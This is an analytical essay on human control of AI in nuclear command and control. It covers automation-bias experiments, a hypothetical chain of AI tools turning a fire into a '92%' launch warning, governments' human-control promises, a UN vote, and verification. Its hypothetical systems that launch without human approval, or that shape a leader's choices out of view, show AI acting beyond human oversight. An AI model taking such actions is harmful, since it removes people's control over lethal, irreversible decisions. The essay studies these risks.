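Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became famous for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought programs like it could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, even if they can.

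One of his reasons was that computers were not wise and so should not be given tasks that demand wisdom. Another was that a computer hasn't lived a human life, so whatever it understands about people will be alien to them. He distinguished deciding, which can be a calculation, from choosing, which is an act of judgement by someone who has to live with the result. He also worried about responsibility. He argued that during the Vietnam War, large military computer systems had grown so complicated that nobody fully understood them, and officers could treat their output as if it had no author.

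John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, attacked the book in a review that year. He thought its vehement, vague moralising could invite authoritarian abuse. He had a point about the vagueness. If wisdom means judging well, a machine might one day demonstrate it. No machine can be wise if wisdom means having lived as a human being, but then Weizenbaum needed to explain why it is better for a life to be saved by a wise person than by a good calculation.

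In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We normally blame people for what they could control and foresee, but the makers and users of a machine that keeps learning can't always foresee what it will do. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to punish the machine.

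One reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. If officials install a launch system knowing it has a one in 1,000 chance each year of firing by mistake, they are responsible for taking that risk, just as an airline is responsible for putting an unsafe aircraft into service. This accounts for much of the responsibility, but after a mistaken launch, nobody would have looked at that night's evidence and chosen to kill. Human organisations can spread responsibility just as thinly, as Weizenbaum's own example from Vietnam suggests.

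Responsibility also matters before anyone acts. In 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, proposed putting the nuclear launch codes in a capsule next to a volunteer's heart. The president would have to kill the volunteer with a knife to get them. Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were horrified and told him that this might distort the president's judgement, and that the president might never push the button. Whether it would distort that judgement or correct it depends on whether someone who orders millions of deaths ought to feel what one death is like. A machine could give those deaths an enormous negative value, but it couldn't face the volunteer as a president would have to.

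### Clifford Johnson goes to court

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, took some of these objections to court in the 1980s. With the support of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, he sued the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, seeking a declaration that a capability to launch on warning in peacetime was unconstitutional. His claim did not cover retaliation in a war that had already begun, or defences that only shoot down missiles.

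His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, made two arguments to a federal appeals court in July 1985. She argued first that only Congress can declare war, and that a launch on a warning that might be false would start one before Congress could act. She also argued that launch on warning gave the president's own power to a computer and took away his discretion. When a judge asked whether Congress could fix these problems, she replied that it could fix only the first.

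Another judge restated Johnson's argument, saying that if a computer will decide whether to strike, then installing it is already a decision to fight a nuclear war under certain conditions. This reasoning fits most proposals for automated retaliation, including Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, in which a president chooses responses in advance. It is less clear whether it fits launch on warning as the United States planned it, because in Blair's timeline the president still has a few minutes to choose.

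The government's lawyer said the issue was whether judges should decide the matter at all, not whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 Supreme Court ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He also asked whether the constitution could really prevent the country from preparing for a missile fired by a submarine off Washington, which might land in three minutes. One judge thought the ability to respond would be a powerful deterrent, and observed that all machines, including cars, are fallible.

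The court upheld the dismissal of the case in November 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted a launch-on-warning policy, and federal courts can't give advisory opinions. The lower court had ruled that the case raised political questions judges weren't competent to decide. Johnson sued again later in the decade, also without success. The courts did not answer his second argument.

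### Would a better machine answer these objections?

If long and honest trials showed a machine making a tenth as many mistakes as people, both in judging missile warnings and in telling unlawful orders from lawful ones, the judge's remark about fallible machines would favour automation. So would the cases of Bales and the officers in Manchuria. Weizenbaum's complaint that computers lack wisdom would be much weaker.

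Machines that perform better could increase the danger of a coup rather than reduce it, because a force that never misses or misunderstands an order is more useful to a tyrant than a clumsy one. To prevent this, the machines would also have to refuse illegitimate orders, and it would have to be impossible for anyone to secretly remove that safeguard.

Brisson's second argument is about legitimacy, the right to make a decision, which is separate from the ability to make it well. A stranger who would govern better than the president still has no right to give the president's orders. A democracy can give authority to unelected bodies, as it does with courts and central banks, so a law or a constitutional amendment might give some authority to a machine. The machine's better performance would be a reason to pass such a law, but would not give it authority without one. Even the law would not settle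 everything, because the people abroad whom a mistaken launch would kill had no vote on it, though that is just as true when a president gives the order.

No test result could refute Weizenbaum's strictest claim, that some choices belong to people however well a computer performs. But following it could lead to many more deaths. Suppose human control carries a 1 per cent chance per decade of an accidental nuclear war that kills 100 million people, and the machine would cut this to 0.1 per cent. Leaving the decision to people would then mean 900,000 more deaths per decade on average. Someone could reply that nobody will ever have figures like these, or that the machine might serve a tyrant. Those are good replies, but they are about whether the machine would really make people safer. Anyone who accepts Weizenbaum's claim has to say that people should keep the decision even if it would.

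## Does a human in the loop still exercise judgement?

A president with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons may still have time only to approve what software recommends. In experiments, people reject a machine's wrong advice more often than critics of automation tend to fear, at least when they can check it. A president facing a missile warning usually can't check the advice, so most of the useful judgement has to come earlier, from the people who design the system and watch its sensors.

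### One warning, from the satellite to the president

Suppose the United States and Russia have been fighting with conventional weapons for a week. Saboteurs set fire to fuel stores at a Russian missile base, and an American satellite picks up the heat. No missile has left the ground. The satellite's data then pass through four hypothetical programs that resemble tools companies and armed forces are developing or discussing. The times roughly follow Blair's timeline for an American launch.

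| Minute | What the software does | What a person could ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discards thousands of heat readings as ordinary fires and keeps 12 flares that look like rocket engines | What else is burning nearby? |
| 3 | Compares the flares with past launches and displays "missile launch, 92%" | Have the flares moved? |
| 6 | Summarises the night's intelligence, starting with a Russian alert and omitting a report of sabotage at fuel stores | What did the summary leave out? |
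| 10 | Lists three ways to retaliate and recommends one | Why is waiting not an option? |

The answers to the first three questions would all make an attack look less likely. The flares are in the middle of a large fire, they haven't moved, and saboteurs have been attacking fuel stores. An officer with access to the satellite data could find out in seconds that the flares are inside the fire. The president, who sees only the 92 per cent, the summary and the three options, would have to think of the right questions and get answers by about minute 17, the deadline for the order. Radar could show by minute 15 that nothing is in the air, but that won't help if the president has already chosen.

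Kimball warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders under pressure may receive machine-written lists of options that omit more creative solutions. In this case, the list lacks even the most obvious alternative.

The first mistake also affects the later outputs. The program that summarises intelligence receives the 92 per cent figure and selects reports that fit it, and the program that writes the options receives both the figure and the summary. The president sees three outputs that agree, although all three depend on the filter's one error. Shanahan thinks a human at the launch decision is not enough, partly because errors can spread in this way.

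Leaders may also not know that AI has shaped what they are reading, especially if it comes from an office outside the nuclear command system. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would give the president a reason to be wary of the summary, but it wouldn't reveal the missing report.

The design of the screen can also affect human judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists, contrasts a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". A designer could choose either for the same satellite image.

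### Do people follow a machine that is wrong?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen in all. The software had mistaken the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

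Agahi cites a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as a more recent example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The strike, on 28 February 2026, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Such cases can't show how common automation bias is, because nobody counts how often people rightly overrule the AI. It is also hard to know whether the same people would have made the same mistake without the software.

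Horowitz and Kahn tried to measure automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. In some rounds they got no advice. In the rest, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

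People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent for people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think the middle group knew enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits. That may be right, but the AI's advice was correct about half the time, so some of the middle group were sensibly correcting themselves.

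A better test is how often people follow wrong advice. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The table covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

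| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all answers in these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change their answer after correct AI advice, as a share of all answers in these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimates in the second row adjust for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. Their 95 per cent ranges are 4 to 12 per cent for the cadets and 15 to 21 per cent for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), whereas the public hardly distinguished between tested and half-tested advisers. Well-trained officers should behave as the cadets did, but the experiment can't show that training was the reason, because the cadets had volunteered and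 the public had answered three years earlier, when AI tools were less familiar.

These results count against the idea that a human in the loop will approve whatever a machine recommends. The cadets followed wrong advice only about one time in 12. But everyone in the experiment judged the aircraft before hearing the advice, whereas the president in the example hears the machine's advice first and has no picture to compare it with. If a machine has usually been right and there is no way to check it, believing it may be reasonable. Teaching presidents about automation bias would therefore do little good unless they also had a way to check the machine.

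An experiment with aircraft silhouettes is also weak evidence of how senior officials would behave with millions of lives at stake. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, wants governments to fund more experimental wargames to find out how AI influences people under that kind of pressure.

### Ignoring a machine that is right

In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation differed slightly, finding that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending towards them. On either account, the ship's computers had information that should have made the crew hesitate.

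Ignoring correct advice was also the more common error in the cadet experiment, but the 44 per cent in the table probably exaggerates how common it was. Judging by the published numbers, that figure seems to include cases in which cadets were already right. The AI's advice would have been correct for about 258 of the 516 answers. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice. If they did as well in the experiment, they already agreed with the advice in about 199 of those 258 cases, which leaves about 59 in which it could have helped them. They took it in 29, so by this rough estimate they ignored good advice about half the time when they needed it. If time pressure made them less accurate than they were during practice, they ignored it more often.

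Either error could start a nuclear war. If the software in the example had recognised the flares as burning fuel, a president who distrusted computers and had just lost an aircraft carrier might have launched anyway. Training people only to doubt machines would make this more likely.

### Putting a number on the risk

Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that a commitment to keep humans in the loop offers little more than "an illusion of safety", because people may trust a machine too much or too little even when it works as intended. They want governments to agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million a year. The idea comes from civil nuclear power. By 1986 the American regulator had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. In this approach, the regulator sets the required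 result and leaves engineers more freedom over how to achieve it.

Saltini and Pan would estimate the risk with an event tree, which follows a fault through each safeguard that might stop it. The tree for a false warning might look like this, with invented numbers.

- The system produces false threat data once a year.
- Other automatic systems fail to correct it one time in 100.
- Human operators fail to catch what remains one time in 100.
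- The president orders a launch one time in 100.

Multiplying these gives a risk of one accidental launch in a million years, which is ten times the proposed limit. If the operators instead check the warning on the same filtered display that produced it, and so miss the error half the time, the risk rises to one launch in 20,000 years, or 500 times the limit. Both versions have humans at two points, so both would satisfy a rule that only required a human in the loop, even though the second is 50 times riskier.

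Nobody can confirm such figures from experience, because it would take about 30 million years without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below one in 10 million a year. An event tree avoids this problem by combining estimates for separate steps, but the human steps are the hardest to estimate, as Saltini and Pan acknowledge. A defence ministry that wanted to install a system could probably reach an acceptable total by adjusting those estimates. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but they think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that promising human control is not enough.

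### What AI could do for the person who decides

The person who decides might still do worse without AI. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, and even Shanahan grants that it could improve early warning and the tracking of enemy forces. Agahi suggests comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. The software in the example made this comparison and still gave the wrong answer, but a program that also tracked the flares' positions would have detected that they weren't moving.

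Reducing false alarms may not reduce mistakes if officers become more likely to believe the ones that remain. Suppose there is one serious false alarm a year and officers wrongly believe one in 100, so they make one such mistake a century. Better software then removes nine out of ten false alarms, leaving one every ten years. If officers come to trust the software so much that they believe ten in 100, they still make one mistake a century. If they believe only two in 100, they make one every 500 years.

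Kahn and colleagues cite some evidence that trust does grow in this way. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied.

AI could also give the president more time. If software had a reliable assessment ready five minutes sooner, the briefing in the example could start at minute 5, and the president would have 12 minutes instead of seven. The missiles' flight time sets the deadline, so the president could use the extra minutes to think, provided nobody pressed for an earlier decision.

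Conventional wars usually have no such deadline, and armed forces can use the time they save to attack faster. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, AI software that helps the American military find targets. Before 2026, 20 people in one army unit used it to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed over 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, which helped the United States hit thousands of targets in a short period. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that AI meant to lengthen the time for nuclear decisions could likewise shorten it.

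An enemy's AI can also reduce the time for human judgement. Shanahan gives the example of a system that reliably finds submarines and mobile missile launchers. A country that feared losing these forces would have more reason to launch early.

Some analysts fear that leaders will act hastily if they merely believe that the other side relies on AI. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, tested how such beliefs affect people in crisis games held in early 2023. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the organisers randomly varied what they knew about a rival power's use of AI. This information had no observable effect on the players' strategy. That is mildly reassuring, but the games don't show how the same people would respond to a display of their own that read "missile launch, 92%".

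Many supporters of AI want it for narrower tasks than the ones in the example. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees benefits in predictive maintenance and operational planning, but also significant risks, some inherent in machine learning. One of his five principles is to maintain meaningful human control over nuclear decisions. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use large language models to understand how conflicts might escalate. Small changes in wording altered the models' advice in simulated crises, so using them this way would be safer in a study that analysts have months to question than in a briefing at minute 10.

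### Six remedies for the false warning

Independent sensors would expose the mistake in the example, because radar would detect nothing by minute 15. But people would have to see the radar data before the software merged them with the satellite data. A program that had already put the probability of an attack at 92 per cent might attribute the lack of radar detections to a fault. After a week of war, the enemy might also have destroyed the radar.

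**Showing uncertainty** would help if the display made clear what the software had not established. "Resembles a launch, movement not confirmed" would prompt the right question at minute 3, but changing "92 per cent" to "85 to 97 per cent" would not. Engineers can check such percentages against missile tests and space launches, but not against real attacks.

**Two-person decisions** reduce the risk of acting on a false warning by less than they would if the two people's errors were independent. If two officials each have a 20 per cent chance of believing a false warning, and their errors are independent, both will believe it 4 per cent of the time. But they are probably looking at the same display, so a warning that misleads one is more likely to mislead the other. If each official has a 38 per cent chance of believing the more convincing half of false warnings and a 2 per cent chance of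 believing the rest, each still believes 20 per cent overall, but both believe a false warning about 7 per cent of the time. Requiring two people to agree also makes them more likely to reject a real warning. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of rejecting it, at least one will do so 36 per cent of the time.

**Training with faulty advice** would be most useful for the officers at minutes 1 and 3. An officer who had seen the software mistake a fire for a launch during an exercise would probably ask to see the discarded readings. The exercises should also include correct advice that is tempting to reject, or they could produce officers like the crew of the *Vincennes*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a later meeting, recommends testing people and software together in realistic conditions, as well as testing the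 software alone.

Even so, training has limits. Analysts who rely on software for years may forget how to read raw satellite data. Kahn and colleagues add that bad results can also come when officers follow procedures that call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants. The fault then lies with the people who wrote the procedures.

**Longer decision times** would work in the example regardless of what caused the error. By minute 30 no warhead would have landed, and the president would know that the warning was false. But this remedy requires forces that would survive a real attack. Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing any proposed use of AI with changes in doctrine that might achieve the same benefit at lower risk. Allowing more time to decide is an obvious example of such a change.

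**Fail-safe reviews** are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks on whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and in 2021 Congress ordered another. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out reviews that cover AI. It points out that earlier reviewers could assume systems behaved largely as designed and engineers could test them adequately, but that both assumptions may be wrong for AI.

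Reviewers could have run recordings of real fires through the whole chain months before the crisis. They might then have found that the filter hid the surrounding blaze and that the list of options didn't include waiting. They would have been less likely to find that the intelligence summary could leave out the sabotage report, because a language model might omit it one night and include it the next.

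A review also goes out of date when someone updates the software or uses it for a new task. The program that wrote the president's summary might have started out condensing maintenance reports. The 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes "firebreaks", which would require a new review, tests and authorisation before a support tool could take on a more sensitive role.

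## What have governments promised about human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have declared in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. Most of the declarations cover only the decision to launch, so they allow machines to produce the warning and advice behind it. No agreement lets one country check whether another is keeping its commitment.

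### How the promises came about

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, recommended that the US government affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who was then at the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Defense Department officials found the idea "weird". He thinks it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of US nuclear policy, almost because those officials had bigger things to worry about.

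The United States, Britain and France made a similar promise in August 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Britain had already said in June that it would keep "human political control" of its weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The British statement is about who is in charge, and it openly allows for the use of AI.

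American officials then pressed China and Russia to follow. The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes* reports one such appeal, by the State Department's Paul Dean. China responded in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council under Biden, considers this statement much narrower than the American one. He also wouldn't call it an agreement, only a sentence that both governments included in their accounts of a meeting.

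Russia has been warier of shared wording. In December 2024 it called human control of weapons that use AI "an important constraint", but it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define them. Pakistan, by contrast, uses that term in its own statement. Russia has a point about definitions, since *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that governments broadly agree on keeping human control but have yet to define which actions it covers.

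Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise in public how it would control them. North Korea's silence is more worrying because its 2022 law on nuclear forces says that a strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. That could mean a launch by a machine or by officers following orders issued in advance.

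### Three systems and eight wordings

The promises sound alike, but they would permit different things. Consider three hypothetical systems.

- A warning classifier labels a satellite signal as a missile launch, and the label goes into the president's briefing without an officer checking it.
- An adviser ranks ways to retaliate. Officers pass the list on unchanged, and the president picks from it.
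- A Perimeter-type arrangement, in the fully automatic form that the Soviet Union probably never put into service, launches without an officer's approval once leaders have switched it on and its conditions are met.

The quotations in the table come from the Arms Control Association's collection of official statements, and some are unofficial translations. The verdicts are interpretations, because the governments haven't explained how they would apply their statements.

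| Promise | Classifier | Adviser | Automatic launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022: human control for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Breaks it | Unclear | Breaks it |
| US report to the 2026 NPT conference: a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions | Unclear | Probably allowed | Breaks it |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025: AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution" of those decisions | Allowed | Allowed | Breaks it, if it uses AI |
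| Biden and Xi, 2024: "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable |
| China's white paper, November 2025: humans take "ultimate responsibility", with weapons systems "under human control" | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably breaks it |
| Russia's report to the 2026 NPT conference: human judgement plays "a decisive role" | Probably allowed | Allowed | Arguable |
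| India, February 2026: "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable |
| Pakistan: supports "meaningful human control" over decisions on use | Unclear | Unclear | Probably breaks it |

Pakistan has also endorsed the outcome document of a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, which repeats the broad wording of 2022. Its stated position is therefore closer to the Western one than to China's or India's.

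The difference between "informing" and "the decision" matters most for the classifier, because a president who acted on its false label alone would still comply with the Biden–Xi statement.

The word "critical" creates a separate problem in the broad wording. Warning software may discard thousands of heat readings a minute, and no officer could approve each one. The promise is impossible to keep if every discard counts as critical, but it hardly restrains the software if none do. The promise's American supporters never meant it to keep AI out. McGuire says that interpreting the policy as "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong", and he expects AI to be hugely beneficial to early warning. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers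 of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). People presumably remain in the loop there, but the promise doesn't specify what they must be able to see or how much time they must have to review it.

The American wording has also become looser. In its 2022 review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The 2026 report omits the quoted words, so a government could arguably comply with a single person at each stage instead of human involvement in every critical action. The omission may only be an abbreviation, and the Arms Control Association treats the report as reaffirming the policy.

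None of the promises clearly forbids using an AI system as an adviser. Such a system could leave waiting off its list of options, and a president who chose from that list would still have kept every promise about the decision.

Even an automatic launch system might not clearly break these promises, because a government could claim that its leaders made the decision when they switched the system on. Clifford Johnson's lawsuit raised a similar point about installing such a computer. The Soviet Union seems to have built Perimeter with an officer in the bunker, and that design would satisfy nearly all the promises. Section 1638 has a different gap, because it restricts the use of AI and a trigger that follows fixed rules may not count as AI.

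It is also unclear whether a promise still applies once a nuclear war has started. McGuire insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but after that he thinks "all bets are off" and AI might make many of the decisions. Perimeter was designed for use at that stage. Vaddi describes a related case in which a president approves one overall option and autonomous weapons already in the region then search for the targets. He says no American nuclear delivery system works this way now, but thinks people might see benefits in it in 30 years.

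Su and colleagues report that in China "nuclear command and control" refers mainly to software for technical command systems, whereas the American definition is much broader. The two governments could therefore sign the same statement about it but exclude different machines.

### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which the Assembly adopted on 1 December as resolution 80/23. It demands "human control and oversight" over the whole of nuclear command, control and communications, whether or not these systems use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying that the systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The demand for human control would cover the classifier, although "oversight" might mean only that a person can step in. The resolution would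 also rule out automatic launch more clearly than most national promises do.

The vote on the United Nations resolution was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. Of these states, China, India and Pakistan abstained.

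The resolution demanded little. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding, and Mexico told the Assembly's disarmament committee that this one created no new mechanism and had no budget implications, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The resolution also takes note of the French and British promise of 2022 and of the Biden–Xi statement, so three of the states that opposed it voted against a text that cites their own policy.

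American objections to a companion resolution on military AI in general suggest one reason for the nuclear vote. The United States said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) quotes it as calling such efforts "a gross violation of national sovereignty" and notes that it had supported the same resolution a year earlier. This can't be the whole explanation, because Britain and France didn't oppose the companion resolution. They presumably objected to outside demands about nuclear command in particular, or to a resolution that treats human control as a stopgap until countries abolish nuclear weapons.

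Other governments gave more specific reasons in the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but complained that the text ignored what is special about human control of nuclear weapons, and that one paragraph seemed to confuse ordinary computer faults with those specific to AI. It also wanted more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Egypt also voted in favour, but thought Mexico had given up too much seeking a consensus that the nuclear powers then rejected. Zimbabwe (2025) voted yes but said its vote was not a licence for any use of nuclear weapons.

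The Swiss criticism is the most useful, because engineers can build very little from a demand for "control and oversight" of everything. But the same criticism applies at least as much to the promises the nuclear powers wrote for themselves.

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. That October, India told the disarmament committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", but its principle covered only the decision to use the weapons.

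Two treaty conferences in 2026 did little to bring the sides together. The NPT review conference ended in May without a consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), so the American and Russian reports to it remain statements by single governments. Later in the year, members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons held their own review conference, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended. ETV Bharat's Telugu-language report *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) says 75 states there called for nuclear weapons to stay entirely under human control.

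### What could inspectors check?

Arms control has worked best on things that are large and hard to move. Satellites can photograph silos. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed inspectors to count the warheads on a missile. It expired in early 2026.

Software is much harder to inspect. The same computer can run a program that waits for an officer's approval or one that doesn't, and a government could switch between them after the inspectors left. Vaddi points out that each military closely guards how it is using AI. Governments would also be unlikely to hand over the code.

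A government could publish a digital fingerprint of its launch software, a short code calculated from the program. Any change to the program would change the fingerprint, so inspectors could later confirm that a copy was unaltered without reading it. But the fingerprint wouldn't show what the program does or whether the missiles use it.

A check on a promise is useful only if a government breaking that promise would find it hard to pass. Suppose one government thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its rival is keeping a promise not to automate launch. Its observers at an exercise see an officer approve the order. An honest rival would always pass this test, but a dishonest one could stage the same scene nine times out of ten. The observers' report should therefore raise the government's estimate only from 70 per cent to about 72.

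Now suppose the rival has also promised to store its warheads away from its missiles, and the inspectors find them in the store. This check works without examining the software, because no program can fire a warhead that is in another building. If a cheat could fool the inspectors only two times in ten, the 70 per cent rises to about 92.

Few nuclear powers would agree to store warheads apart from missiles they want ready at short notice, and storage practices may be moving away from such separation. Su and colleagues note that India now keeps Agni missiles in sealed canisters, which allows warheads to be mounted in advance. Submarines on patrol also couldn't store their warheads elsewhere.

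The use of AI for warning and advice is even harder to check, because it leaves no physical trace like a stored warhead. Governments could at least exchange definitions, describe how they test their systems and say which posts a person must fill. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states start by telling one another which features of AI systems they find destabilising. A false answer would be hard to detect, but an honest disagreement would be informative. If China said it considered software for tracking mobile missiles more dangerous than an automated warning display, the United States would learn that its promise about human control didn't address China's main fear.

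### Breaking a promise or faking one

Lack of time is the most obvious reason to break a promise of human control. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, including one at an air base near its nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use more AI. A promise of human control over everything that informs a nuclear decision would be very hard to keep in 45 seconds, although Pakistan would need an answer that quickly only if it meant to retaliate before the missile landed.

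Whether a state would hide a breach depends on the machine. An automatic launch system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, so a government that wanted it for deterrence would have to reveal it at some point. (Perimeter was secret, but it was also meant to restrain Soviet leaders.) The classifier and the adviser work just as well in secret. A government could therefore break the broad promise of 2022 for years without anyone abroad noticing. Its own leaders might not notice either, if officers gradually stopped checking a program that was usually right.

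A state may also falsely promise human control to gain diplomatic credit while keeping an automatic option in reserve. This is the reverse of bluffing about having an automated launch system.

### A binding rule or national policy?

Supporters of flexible national policy can argue that nobody yet knows which uses of AI will make nuclear weapons safer. A treaty written today might ban a warning program that would catch the next false alarm. National rules can also be more exact than a public treaty, because a secret order can specify which officer must check which sensor. And if no one can detect cheating, a treaty mainly restrains governments that would have behaved well anyway.

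The case for a binding rule starts from how easily governments can change their present promises. The American wording became looser between 2022 and 2026, and no other country had to agree. Section 1638 is a law, but it only says what AI "should not" compromise. Negotiating a treaty would force governments to settle what they mean by control, and the treaty would give an officer or a legislator grounds to object to a forbidden programme. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

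The lack of inspections matters more to a country that would give up more by signing a ban on automatic launch systems. Suppose such a system has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of firing by mistake. For a country whose submarines already deter its enemies, installing one might reduce the yearly chance of an attack by only 0.02 percentage points. That country is safer without the system even if its rival cheats, so it could sign an unverified ban and lose nothing. For a country that fears a single strike could kill all its leaders, the reduction might be 0.3 points. Signing would leave that country 0.2 points worse off, and it would want strong proof that its rivals were also complying, or a better way to protect its command posts.

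An unverified ban would therefore appeal most to the countries that need automation least. That is a weakness, but some of those countries have very large arsenals, and each system they decided not to build would be one fewer that could fire by mistake.

Flexible commitments seem better suited to systems that warn and advise, because the benefits could be large, the technology is changing and cheating would be almost impossible to detect. A binding rule suits launch systems better, because countries would give up much less by accepting it. McGuire thinks countries will probably need fully autonomous conventional weapons, but would still be comfortable with a clear ban on fully autonomous nuclear ones, since they may add little military value.

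Such a rule would have to close the gap in the Biden–Xi sentence. It could forbid launching any nuclear weapon unless a person orders the launch after the attack has been detected, so that switching on a machine beforehand would not count as the decision to launch. This would ban a fully automatic Perimeter but allow one with an officer in the bunker. The dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would be an obvious place to propose it.
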